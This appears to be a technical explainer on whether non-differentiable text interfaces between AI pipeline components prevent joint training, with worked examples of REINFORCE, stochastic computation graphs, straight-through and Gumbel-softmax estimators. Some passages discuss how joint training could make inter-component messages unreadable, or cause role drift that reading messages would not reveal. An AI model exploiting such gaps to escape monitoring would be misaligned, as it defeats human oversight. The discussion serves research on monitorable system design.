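# Do non-differentiable interfaces stop AI components from being optimized together?

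## What is a non-differentiable interface, and why might it keep components separate?

Many AI systems have several parts that pass work to one another. For example, one part writes a search query, a search engine fetches documents, and a language model reads them and answers. In a 2024 essay for the Berkeley AI Research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They reported that, according to the data company Databricks, 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval (the model answers with the help of fetched documents) and 30% chained several steps.

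A component is a separately defined part of an AI system, and a pipeline is a set of components connected so that the output of one is input to another. Components often pass each other text or a choice from a list. The boundary between them is then a non-differentiable interface, meaning that a small change upstream gives no usable derivative downstream. Since neural networks learn by following derivatives, such an interface might make it impossible to train the two sides as one system, and so keep the components modular. This would disappoint engineers who want to improve a whole pipeline at once, but people who want to monitor AI systems by reading the messages between their parts would welcome it.

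### Gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a program runs the network on an example and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. It then works out how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. That rate is a derivative, and the full list of these derivatives is the gradient. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many times.

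Backpropagation is the method that computes the gradient, working from the output back to the input. Take two components with one weight each. The upstream component multiplies its input by a, and the downstream component multiplies whatever it receives by b. Let the input be 1, a = 2 and b = 3. The message between them is 2 and the output is 6. If the right output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. Now go backwards:

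- the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the output rises (twice the error of 1);
- the output rises at a rate of 3 as the message rises (that is b);
- the message rises at a rate of 1 as a rises (that is the input).

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is the product of these, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. It is positive, so lowering a slightly reduces the loss. Subtracting one hundredth of the derivative changes a from 2 to 1.94, the output to 5.82 and the loss to about 0.67.

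The factor of 3 in that product is the downstream component's weight, so the correction to a depends on what that component does with the message. Nobody had to specify what a good message looks like. This is a simple case of joint optimization, which means adjusting two or more components to improve one measure of the whole system's result. It works here because every step in the calculation has a derivative. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls end-to-end optimization of a single network straightforward for this reason, and contrasts it with compound systems, whose components are not differentiable.

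### Where the derivative breaks

Consider a pipeline that has to answer the question "In what year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House win the Pritzker Prize?" A query writer, which is a language model, turns the question into a search query. A search engine scores documents against the query and returns the best few. A reader, which is another language model, takes the question and the documents and produces an answer. A grader gives a final reward of 1 if the answer is 2003 and 0 if it is anything else. One complete run of this kind is an episode. (The Berkeley essay discusses almost the same system, except that a single language model writes the query and also answers.)

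The query writer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. The program then picks a single token, and that choice does not vary smoothly. Suppose the query so far is "Sydney Opera House", the next word is "history" with probability 0.6 or "architect" with probability 0.4, and the program takes the likelier one. If a small change to a weight makes the probabilities 0.599 and 0.401, the query still ends in "history". The search engine returns the same documents, the reader gives the same answer, and the loss stays the same, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero. If the weight keeps changing in that direction until "architect" becomes likelier, the search engine returns different documents, and the answer may go from wrong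 to right in one jump. The loss has no derivative at that jump. Gradient training therefore gets no information about which way to change the weight, even when changing one word would improve the query.

Language models usually sample the next token according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. With either method, a slight change in the probabilities almost always leaves any particular choice unchanged. When tokens are sampled, however, the average reward over many draws changes smoothly, and the score-function estimator relies on this.

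The search engine is also non-differentiable, because it ranks documents and cuts off the list. If it returns five documents, raising the sixth document's score has no effect until that document overtakes the fifth. An ordinary word-matching engine may also have no trained weights to adjust. Tool use involves the same kind of discrete choice, since a model outputs the name of a tool and the program runs that tool, not a mixture of 60% calculator and 40% web search.

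Backpropagation works normally within the reader. The reader converts each incoming token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient of the reader's loss runs back through all its layers to those embeddings. For example, it shows how the loss would fall if the embedding of "Utzon" shifted slightly in some direction. But no word in the vocabulary corresponds to the shifted embedding, and no smooth formula connects the embedding to the search engine's choice of document, so backpropagation stops at the embeddings.

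*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language-model agents, describes a text channel in which the sender decodes into discrete tokens and the receiver encodes them again. It calls this the language bottleneck. The systems it surveys instead pass internal representations directly through a latent channel, and derivatives can mathematically pass through such a channel. The break in differentiability therefore comes from the message format that designers chose. Two components can run on different computers, belong to different teams and still have a differentiable interface, if they exchange continuous numbers and both keep a record of how they computed them.

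### The argument for a barrier

Set out in steps, the case for expecting separate components runs like this:

1. No derivative of the final loss crosses the boundary.
2. Therefore one component's errors do not shape another component.
3. Therefore people can go on designing the components separately, reading what passes between them, and replacing one without touching the rest.

Researchers who study compound AI systems describe non-differentiability as an obstacle to optimization, some more strongly than others. Zaharia and colleagues wrote that components such as search engines and code interpreters are non-differentiable and so require new methods of optimization. Lee and colleagues say much the same. *Optimas* (2025), which presents a method for tuning such systems, calls end-to-end optimization "fundamentally challenging" because the systems are non-differentiable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues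 (2025) write in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* that non-differentiable interactions make end-to-end gradient methods "inapplicable".

Almost none of these authors concludes that the missing derivative will keep the components from adapting to each other. They treat it as an obstacle and describe ways around it. Zaharia and colleagues want the language model tuned to write queries that suit its particular retriever, and the retriever tuned to suit that language model. Lee and colleagues review 26 works on optimizing compound systems. A few pages after using the word "inapplicable", Wang and colleagues train two components jointly on preferences about the system's final output. *Learning to Communicate* (2026), whose subtitle announces a move toward end-to-end optimization, comes closest to saying that the components stay separate, but it observes only that turning internal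 reasoning into discrete tokens can prevent communication from being optimized jointly with that reasoning.

The conclusion about modularity comes from a different source, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task and calling on others, rather than one general-purpose agent. He named this arrangement comprehensive AI services. The report relies heavily on modularity. Drexler writes that software architectures are defined by their functions and interfaces, and that their most basic principles are modularity and abstraction, which he describes as "partitioning functionality and then decoupling functionality from implementation". He expects these principles to hold for superintelligent-level services too. Developers could test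 components separately, reuse the reliable ones in new systems, and monitor information flows at the boundaries even if the inside of every component is opaque.

Drexler gives three reasons for building systems from separate components, none of which depends on missing gradients: engineers have built complex systems this way for decades, real tasks divide into loosely connected subtasks, and a skill learned in depth for many uses tends to be more robust than one learned inside a single application. He considers end-to-end reinforcement learning (training a system directly on a reward for its results) compatible with the services model, as a way to build the individual services. In a passage on matching tasks to services, he asks the reader to imagine jointly training the components that request a service and those that provide it, so that their internal representations line up. He concedes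 that if end-to-end training did scale to very broad systems, the functions of components might no longer be identifiable, separable, or open to intensive training and testing.

More recent engineering work gives similar reasons for making components replaceable. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, point out that a retriever or external tools can give a system new knowledge and abilities without retraining the model, and that builders can audit and update a safety filter without modifying the model behind it. In their three case studies, compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models while cutting cost by up to 71% and response time by up to 60%. These benefits are reasons to want separate components, but they don't ensure that the components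 stay separate once someone trains the whole system on its overall result.

The whole argument does not appear in any of these sources. It combines a premise from one literature with a conclusion from another, and the inferences connecting them are weak. The step from "no derivative" to "no influence" fails because one component's errors can shape another without derivatives. For example, a developer can try a hundred versions of the query writer's instructions and keep the one that gets the most right answers from the reader. The reader's failures have then helped determine what the query writer does. The last inference also has a gap, because a query writer that was never trained alongside a reader could still produce queries that no human can follow if its own training rewarded them.

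### The dispute over Drexler's report

Within weeks of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah (2019) raised a version of this problem on the forum LessWrong, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. As he described Drexler's model, services interact through clearly defined channels of communication, which makes the system interpretable even when each service is a black box. Shah doubted that such systems would stay competitive. The lesson of deep learning, he wrote, is that training something end to end, when possible, works better than a structured approach. He said this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be under way in robotics. He expected structured systems to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them gradually, task by task. In the comments, he wrote that he expected "lots of gains to be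 had by removing the boundaries between services".

In emails that Shah posted with permission, Drexler replied that unified agents seem efficient only because they look simple, and that they look simple only because their mechanism is hidden inside a conceptually opaque box.

The commenter jvmncs then asked why anyone had to choose between modular services and end-to-end training, and why the services could not be differentiable with respect to each other. In the commenter's example, a language model supplies text classifiers, a keyboard auto-correct and a translation system. Each could send its error information back to the shared model, improving the representation they all use. Where the connections were not fully differentiable, jvmncs suggested treating the network of services as a stochastic computation graph (a map of a computation in which some steps are random draws) and training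 it by approximate backpropagation. The result would be a spectrum from fully modular services to a single system trained end to end.

Shah replied that he broadly agreed and rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. He thought the main issue in such a scenario would be opacity, because the learned representation would become increasingly specialized between the services, more integrated across them, and "less interpretable to humans".

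Neither party in this exchange treats the boundary as something that training cannot cross. They disagree about the downsides of crossing it. In the commenter's main example, however, the services share continuous representations, which were never readable in the way a sentence is. Nobody in the thread had evidence on the separate empirical question of whether English sentences passed between components would change in the same way under the same pressure.

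Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, observed that Drexler and his critics all accept that interfaces are easier to see and control than the insides of services. They disagree about efficiency, specifically how large a chunk of work a single service will naturally take over. Hanson, an economist, compared this to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. A firm does better to make whatever it must coordinate tightly with its core decisions and buy the rest. He quoted the blogger Peter McCluskey's remark that modularity normally makes software development easier but seems less important for machine learning, and another critic's view that insisting on human-comprehensible interfaces "will be very uncompetitive". Hanson thought it a vast exaggeration to infer from the success of loosely structured networks that much larger systems would have little internal structure.

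### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from running together three claims that can be true or false independently.

*Backpropagation stops at a non-differentiable interface.* For a plain discrete choice, as with the flipped word in the query, this follows from calculus. It holds unless the designer replaces the choice with a continuous approximation.

Training pressure is the tendency of training to change a component in whatever way raises the score it is trained on. That score determines whether the pressure crosses the text interface between the query writer and the reader. If the query writer learns only from examples of good queries that people have written, the reader's mistakes do not affect its training. If it learns from the final reward, they do, even though the text interface is the same, and whatever method the trainer uses to turn reward into changed weights.

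*The division of labour survives.* This one concerns the finished system, specifically whether the query writer still writes queries, whether a person can read them, and whether another reader could replace the present one. Pressure across the boundary does not by itself determine whether the division survives. Drexler cites a translation network by Shazeer and colleagues in which a managing component sends sentence fragments to a few "experts" out of thousands. The experts began as undifferentiated small networks and specialized during training without anyone assigning them roles, although in aspects of language that Drexler calls peculiar. So joint training can produce a division of labour, though not necessarily one a designer would have chosen. It could also erode an assigned one. A query writer under pressure from the final reward might learn to guess the answer and write "Utzon Pritzker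 Prize 2003", so that the search returns pages that agree with the guess. The message is still a readable query and the score may well go up, but the query writer has taken over part of the reader's job, a form of role drift. Reading the messages might not reveal this. A better check would be to test the pipeline on questions where the query writer guesses wrong, and see whether the reader still finds the right answer.

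## How can a final score train a component that only outputs text?

Suppose the query writer in the Sydney Opera House example samples its words, so that it follows "Sydney Opera House" with "architect" on 40% of runs and "history" on 60%. Suppose also that the pipeline answers correctly on 70% of the "architect" runs and 10% of the "history" runs. The average reward is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a small change to a weight raises the share of "architect" runs to 40.1%, the average reward rises to 0.3406. Each run still ends in a 1 or a 0, but the average over runs changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a derivative.

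Anyone who knew the 70% and the 10% could calculate that derivative directly. In practice nobody knows them, because they depend on everything the search engine and the reader do. The score-function estimator estimates the derivative from the runs alone.

The component has to sample. If it always takes its top-scoring option, the gradient is zero or undefined, as Wu (2022) notes in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*.

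### The derivation

Let m be the message that the component sends, and p(m) the probability that it sends m with its present weights. Let R(m) be the average reward that follows m. (If later steps are random, a single run supplies one draw from that average.) The average reward over all runs is a sum over every possible message:

J = Σ p(m) R(m)

Now take the gradient with respect to the component's weights, written ∇. The weights affect p(m), but they do not affect R(m), because once the message is fixed, the rest of the pipeline behaves the same way whatever weights produced it. So

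∇J = Σ R(m) ∇p(m)

This is correct but useless as it stands, since the sum runs over every text the component could write. The trick is to turn it into an average over messages that the component actually sends. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p(m) = ∇p(m) / p(m), which rearranges to ∇p(m) = p(m) ∇log p(m). Substituting,

∇J = Σ p(m) R(m) ∇log p(m) = E[ R ∇log p(m) ]

where E means the average over messages sampled from the component. A trainer can therefore run the pipeline, note the reward, and multiply it by the gradient of the log-probability of the message that the component happened to send. One such product may be far from the true gradient, but the average of many approaches it. The estimate has no bias, in other words. Statisticians call ∇log p(m) the score function, and "score" in that name has nothing to do with the reward.

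The vector ∇log p(m) points in the direction that makes m more probable. A reward of 1 moves the weights in that direction, and a reward of 0 leaves them alone. Since the probabilities of all messages must always add up to 1, making some messages more probable makes others less so, and the average of ∇log p(m) is exactly zero. If every message earned the same reward, the pushes would cancel. The gradient is therefore a covariance between the reward and the score function, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a long review of such methods, points out. (The zero average also lets trainers subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce the estimator's considerable variance.)

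The derivation holds only if the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and the weights don't change which outcomes are possible. The review gives an example that breaks the second condition, in which the reward is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average reward is θ/2, so the true derivative is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2. A language model normally avoids this problem because it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can bring it back.

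According to the same review, several groups derived the estimator independently in the 1960s, one while working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named the method REINFORCE and developed it for neural networks whose units behave randomly.

### Nothing downstream needs a derivative

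In the formula, the reward R is just a number. The trainer differentiates the log-probability of the message, which the sending component computes, but never differentiates the process that turned the message into a reward. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) states that the estimator does not require backpropagation through the downstream function or the sample.

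The trainer only has to be able to run the downstream part and see the result, so that part can be a search engine with a hard cutoff at five documents. It can be a compiler and a set of unit tests, with a reward of 1 if the program passes. It can also be another company's model behind an API, or a person who reads the output and presses one of two buttons.

In the two-weight network, backpropagation needed the downstream component's internal weight of 3. The score-function estimator works without using the component's internals, but the component still affects the correction because it helps determine which messages earn a reward.

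### An example with two messages

Component A has one weight, θ. It sends message 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ), which is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise sends message 0. Component B is a black box that succeeds with probability 0.8 when it receives message 1 and 0.3 when it receives message 0. The reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Someone who knew B's success rates could find the gradient by ordinary calculus. The average reward is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the gradient is p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.3). At θ = 0, where p = 0.5, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

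Now suppose nobody knows the rates. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p if A sent message 1 and −p if it sent message 0. Both cases fit the single expression m − p, so the estimate from one run is R(m − p). (Williams derives the same factor for a unit of this type, multiplied by the unit's input.) At p = 0.5 there are four kinds of run:

| Message | B's result | Share of runs | Estimate R(m − p) |
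| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | success | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | +0.5 |
| 1 | failure | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | success | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | −0.5 |
| 0 | failure | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is the true gradient, although no single run gives this value. Some runs change θ in the wrong direction, since a success after message 0 makes message 0 more likely. But successes after message 1 are more common, so the average update makes message 1 more likely. Increasing θ by 0.125 raises p to about 0.531 and the average reward from 0.55 to about 0.566.

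Suppose we replace B with one that succeeds with probability 0.3 after message 1 and 0.8 after message 0. The average estimate becomes −0.125, and the same training procedure moves A toward message 0. With a third B that succeeds 60% of the time whichever message it receives, single runs still give +0.5 or −0.5, but they average to zero. A's starting weight, its training code and the interface are identical in all three cases, so the differences in what A learns come only from how B responds to the messages.

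An estimate that is right on average does not guarantee a good final result. Williams discusses an example closely related to this one, in which a learner with two actions always ends up committed to one of them. On average, each step moves the learner toward the better action, but it always has some chance of getting stuck on the worse one.

### From one message to a whole pipeline

Real messages contain many tokens. A message's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If "Sydney Opera House architect" is four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.4, the message has probability 0.27 and log-probability −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.05 − 0.92 = −1.30.

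The gradient is likewise a sum of four gradients, which ordinary backpropagation inside the query writer computes. These gradients differ in size. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 minus its probability. This is 0.1 for "Sydney" and 0.6 for "architect", so a rewarded run changes the uncertain choice most.

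The same step extends the method to several components. In the running example, the query writer A produces a query q, the search engine returns documents d, and the reader B produces an answer a. The probability of the full run, given the question, is

P(run) = p_A(q | question) × s(d | q) × p_B(a | question, d)

where s describes the search engine. (If the engine always returns the same documents for the same query, s is simply 1 for those documents.) The logarithm of this product is a sum of three terms, and A's weights appear directly only in the log-probability of q. The term for the search engine contains no trainable weights, so it drops out of the gradient even if nobody could write it down. What remains is one estimate for each trainable component:

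- for the query writer, R ∇log p_A(q | question);
- for the reader, R ∇log p_B(a | question, d).

Both components' updates use the same final reward, and each update uses only its own component's log-probability. No one has to label good queries or decide how much of the reward to assign to each component. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of update to train networks of language-model components that pass text to each other.

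Separate updates of this kind can amount to true joint optimization. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* for agents that act separately and share a reward. If each agent follows its own gradient, every update is the same as the one a central learner would make by adjusting all the agents' weights together. The agents do not need to know one another's choices, but they do have to learn at the same time.

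*Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2019) proved a similar result for networks in which some components receive the outputs of others. Each component treats all the others as part of its environment and applies something like REINFORCE to its own inputs and outputs. If each component's gradient estimate is unbiased, together they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the network's total reward, without backpropagation between components. The theorem holds for the weights at a given moment, but each component's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

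Agents that follow the joint gradient can still miss the best joint behaviour. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. One agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5, and a branch where the two agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. If the other agent acts more or less at random, the safe branch is better, so the first agent learns to take it every time. The other agent's behaviour then no longer affects the reward, so it gets no training signal to become predictable, and the pair can stay at 5 indefinitely.

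### A current version with language models

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to pipelines much like the running example. In one kind of pipeline, a query writer and a retriever alternate for several rounds, and then another component writes the response from everything retrieved. The method adapts GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training a single language model on rewards.

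For each task, the program runs the pipeline several times, scores each final output, and assigns that score as the reward for every language-model call in the run. It then groups comparable calls across runs, such as every second call to the query writer. From each call's reward, it subtracts the group's average and divides the result by the group's spread. The update makes the tokens in calls with above-average rewards more probable and those in calls with below-average rewards less probable. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference model, so its updates are not exactly the plain score-function estimate, but the reward still affects the weights through the probabilities of sampled tokens.

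Only a component's extracted output, such as the follow-up query, goes to the next component, while its reasoning stays local. But the training update covers all the tokens that the component generated, so the final reward also affects reasoning that isn't passed on. The method allows separate weights for each component, but in the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, the trainable components all share one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model. Updates from writing queries and updates from writing answers therefore change the same weights.

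### Stochastic computation graphs

In the 2019 discussion of Drexler's services, the commenter jvmncs suggested treating a network of services as a stochastic computation graph. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) introduced these graphs and gives a general method for estimating gradients in systems that mix smooth calculations with random choices.

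The graph has three types of node. Input nodes hold things set from outside, including the weights. Deterministic nodes compute a fixed function of the nodes that feed them. Stochastic nodes draw a random value from a distribution that depends on the nodes that feed them. Some deterministic nodes are costs, and the aim is to reduce their expected sum. (A reward is a negative cost.)

The gradient for any weight then has two parts. The first part comes from the random choices that the weight influences without another random choice in between. Each of these choices contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by the sum of the losses downstream of it, and the first part is the total of these contributions. The second part comes from any losses that the weight influences through smooth calculations alone, and ordinary backpropagation computes it.

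In the running example, the query writer's weights affect later steps only through the query it samples. Schulman and colleagues show that the weights can then be trained even if later functions are non-differentiable and the probabilities of later random steps are unknown. The search engine's cutoff therefore doesn't prevent the query writer from being trained.

Counting only downstream costs also removes some noise from the updates. If each search incurs a fee, the query writer's update includes it, but the reader's update leaves it out because the reader's answer cannot affect a fee the system has already paid.

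The recipe also works when backpropagation can train only some of the components. Suppose the trainer has the correct answer and scores the reader by the log-probability it gives to that answer. This score is differentiable with respect to the reader's weights, so backpropagation can train the reader. The same score can serve as the query writer's reward. In code, the trainer defines a substitute loss whose gradient equals the required estimate, and standard software differentiates it.

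*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) uses these graphs to describe language agents, which are systems where a language model acts through tools. For example, it represents answering with retrieved documents as a deterministic retrieval node followed by a stochastic language-model node. Although the graphs describe the whole system, the paper's experiments train only the language-model node.

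*Aviary* trains the model by running the agent, keeping the runs whose reward exceeds a threshold, fine-tuning the model to imitate them, and repeating. This is close to the score-function estimator. If rewards are 1 or 0, failed runs contribute nothing to either method, and imitating successful runs from the current round pushes the weights in the same direction as R ∇log p. The match is not exact in *Aviary* because Narayanan and colleagues also keep successful runs from earlier rounds.

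### What the method needs

The component has to sample its output and keep some variety. In the two-message example, the gradient is 0.125 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.005 when p = 0.99, because A rarely sends the other message. If A always sends the same message, there is no second message whose score can be compared with the first.

The trainer needs the log-probability of the sampled output and access to the weights that produced it. This method can therefore train a component whose output goes to a model behind a paid API, but an outsider cannot use it to change the API model's own weights.

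The reward must also depend on the output, at least on average. If the reader ignores the documents and answers from memory, every query gets the same reward, so the query writer can't learn anything from the final score. The same is true of the third version of B in the example.

The downstream components need neither derivatives nor trainable weights.

Backpropagation still stops at the non-differentiable interface. In every example above, the gradient calculation for the query writer ends at its own token probabilities. The reader's behavior can still shape the query writer's training, provided that the query writer learns from a final reward that its messages affect. If the reader is frozen, the query writer adapts to it. If both learn, their separate updates together estimate the gradient of the whole pipeline's reward, which is full joint optimization.

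A final reward can still train the component, but it carries less information than backpropagation would. Backpropagation would show how to adjust every part of the message, while the reward is a single number for a message the component has already tried. When the query "Sydney Opera House history" earns a 0, the score does not show which word was wrong, and training can reinforce "architect" only after the query writer has sampled it.

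## How can gradients pass through a discrete choice?

When the component that receives a message is a neural network, backpropagation through it gives a gradient at each incoming embedding. The score-function estimator does not use this gradient, which leaves out a lot of useful information. The only missing derivative is that of the chosen token with respect to the sender's probabilities. Several methods put a substitute derivative there and then run ordinary backpropagation through both components. The substitute is usually somewhat wrong, so these methods introduce some bias, but they provide a more detailed signal.

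### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator makes a real discrete choice in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it pretends that the sender passed on its probabilities instead. The usual code gives the downstream component this value:

choice + probabilities − stop(probabilities)

Here "stop" means that the software treats a quantity as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the downstream component receives the plain choice. Only the middle term has a derivative, so the gradient flows back through the probabilities.

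A component that sends a single bit shows what can go wrong. It sends m = 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and m = 0 otherwise, and the downstream loss is f(m) = (m − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for a 0 and 0.3025 for a 1, so the component should always send 0. The average loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p, and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.1p(1 − p), which is 0.021 at p = 0.3. The derivative is positive, so training should lower θ.

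The straight-through estimator takes the slope of f at the bit that the component sent, which is 2(m − 0.45), and multiplies it by p(1 − p) = 0.21, the derivative of p:

| Bit sent | Share of runs | Slope of f | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.189 |

The average is 0.3 × 0.231 − 0.7 × 0.189 = −0.063, which has the wrong sign and is three times too large in magnitude. Averaging over more runs only brings the estimate closer to this wrong value.

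For any p, the average straight-through gradient is p(1 − p) × 2(p − 0.45). It is negative when p is below 0.45 and positive when p is above, so training moves p toward 0.45 from either side. Starting from p = 0.3, this raises the average loss from 0.2325 to 0.2475, although it could have fallen to 0.2025.

The cause is the shape of f between 0 and 1, the only two values the component can send. At m = 0, the curve slopes down toward 0.45, where the loss would be zero. The estimator uses that slope even though the component can't send 0.45.

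If f were a straight line between 0 and 1, its slope would equal the difference in loss between the two bits, and the estimator would be exact. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a choice among any number of options, the straight-through estimator on average replaces the difference in loss between two options with the slope at one of them times the distance to the other. This is a first-order approximation, so its accuracy depends on how sharply the downstream function bends between options. Liu and colleagues also trained 128 bits at once on the problem above, with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3, and the straight-through estimator did poorly with all three.

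### Gumbel-softmax

Another approach starts from the Gumbel-max trick, a different way of drawing a random choice. Suppose a component chooses among options with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. For each option, the trick draws a separate random number g from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can do by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). It then adds each g to the logarithm of that option's probability and picks the option with the largest total. This selects each option with exactly its intended probability.

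The advantage is that the noise no longer depends on the weights. Once the program has drawn it, the totals vary smoothly with the weights, and the only step without a derivative is picking the largest. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax, a smooth function that turns the totals into positive shares adding up to 1:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how closely the result resembles a single choice.

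If three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise comes out as 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.593, −0.004 and −1.309. The Gumbel-max trick picks option 2 because its total is the largest. The softmax gives the following shares. The last column is the derivative of option 2's share with respect to its own log-probability, y₂(1 − y₂)/τ.

| τ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Derivative for option 2 |
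| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.334 | 0.376 | 0.290 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.548 | 0.148 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.724 | 0.053 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.028 |

At a high temperature, the downstream component receives a blend that no real run would contain, and training on blends causes bias. In the one-bit example, a blend of 0.45 has a loss of zero, so the sending component could learn to produce a value it can never send in use. As the temperature τ falls, the blend gets closer to a real choice, but the derivative varies more from one draw to the next, so the estimates have higher variance. For this draw at τ = 0.1, the derivative is only 0.028. If the noise had left options 1 and 2 nearly tied, each with a share of about 0.5, it would have been 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

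Jang and colleagues dealt with this by starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero. Various schedules worked for them. The schedule mattered more in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), where lowering the temperature too quickly badly damaged training. In that system, one part of a network generates programs in a discrete language that the network develops during training, and another part interprets them. With Gumbel-softmax in both parts, the system scored 97% on new combinations of what it had learned. The score fell to 76% without Gumbel-softmax in the generator and to 5% without it in the interpreter.

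The straight-through variant of Gumbel-softmax gives the downstream component the real choice and uses the softmax only in the backward pass. This avoids blends of options but brings back the mismatch between the forward and backward passes. Jang and colleagues compared the methods on a network that encodes each image of a handwritten digit as 20 ten-way choices and then reconstructs the image. The loss (lower is better) was 101.5 with plain Gumbel-softmax, 107.8 with its straight-through variant and 110.9 with the ordinary straight-through estimator.

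### Attempts to reduce the noise and the bias

*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) uses the fact that many different noise draws lead to the same choice. In the example above, option 2 wins with noise of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3. It would also win with 0, 3 and 0, but the softmax derivative would be different. The downstream component receives option 2 either way, so this difference only adds random variation to the gradient estimate. The method makes the choice, runs the downstream component once, and then averages the softmax derivative over many noise draws that would have produced that choice. The extra draws take little computation because they don't require running the downstream component again.

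This average (the Gumbel-Rao estimator) has the same mean as the straight-through variant of Gumbel-softmax at the same temperature, so it has the same bias, and its variance is never higher. Because the averaging reduces noise, a trainer can use a lower temperature, which does reduce the bias. Paulus and colleagues found faster training and generally better results, especially at low temperatures and with few examples per update. Larger batches average away the same noise, so the method helps less with them.

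Later comparisons were less favourable to Gumbel-Rao. Liu and colleagues thoroughly tuned every method and trained digit-encoding networks in six sizes. Gumbel-Rao had an average loss of 107.06, higher than the 105.20 of the older straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

Liu and colleagues' own method, ReinMax, attacks the bias. Where the straight-through estimator uses the slope at one option to predict the difference in loss, ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at both. In the one-bit example the slopes are 1.1 and −0.9, and their average is 0.1, exactly the true difference. (It is exact because f is quadratic. For other curves it is a second-order approximation.)

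ReinMax does this without running the downstream component on both bits. For a single bit, its formula multiplies the slope by (1 − p)/2 after a 1 and by p/2 after a 0. At p = 0.3 the multipliers are 0.35 and 0.15, and the two possible estimates are 0.385 and −0.135. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.3 × 0.385 − 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.021, the true gradient. The rarer bit gets the larger multiplier, so the two slopes count equally over many runs.

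On the six digit-encoding networks, ReinMax had an average loss of 103.21, compared with 116.72 for the plain straight-through estimator, and took almost no extra computing time. On ListOps, which tests whether a model can work out the structure of nested arithmetic expressions, ReinMax reached 68.07% accuracy and straight-through Gumbel-softmax 67.30%. That gain is hard to tell from chance because the results varied by one to two and a half points between runs.

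ReinMax's drawback is that its estimates are noisier than the straight-through estimator's. Even in the one-bit example, its two possible estimates are 0.52 apart, compared with 0.42 for straight-through. On a small digit-encoding network, Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the difference to a term in ReinMax that mixes the sampled choice into the probabilities, so the substitute derivative changes with every draw.

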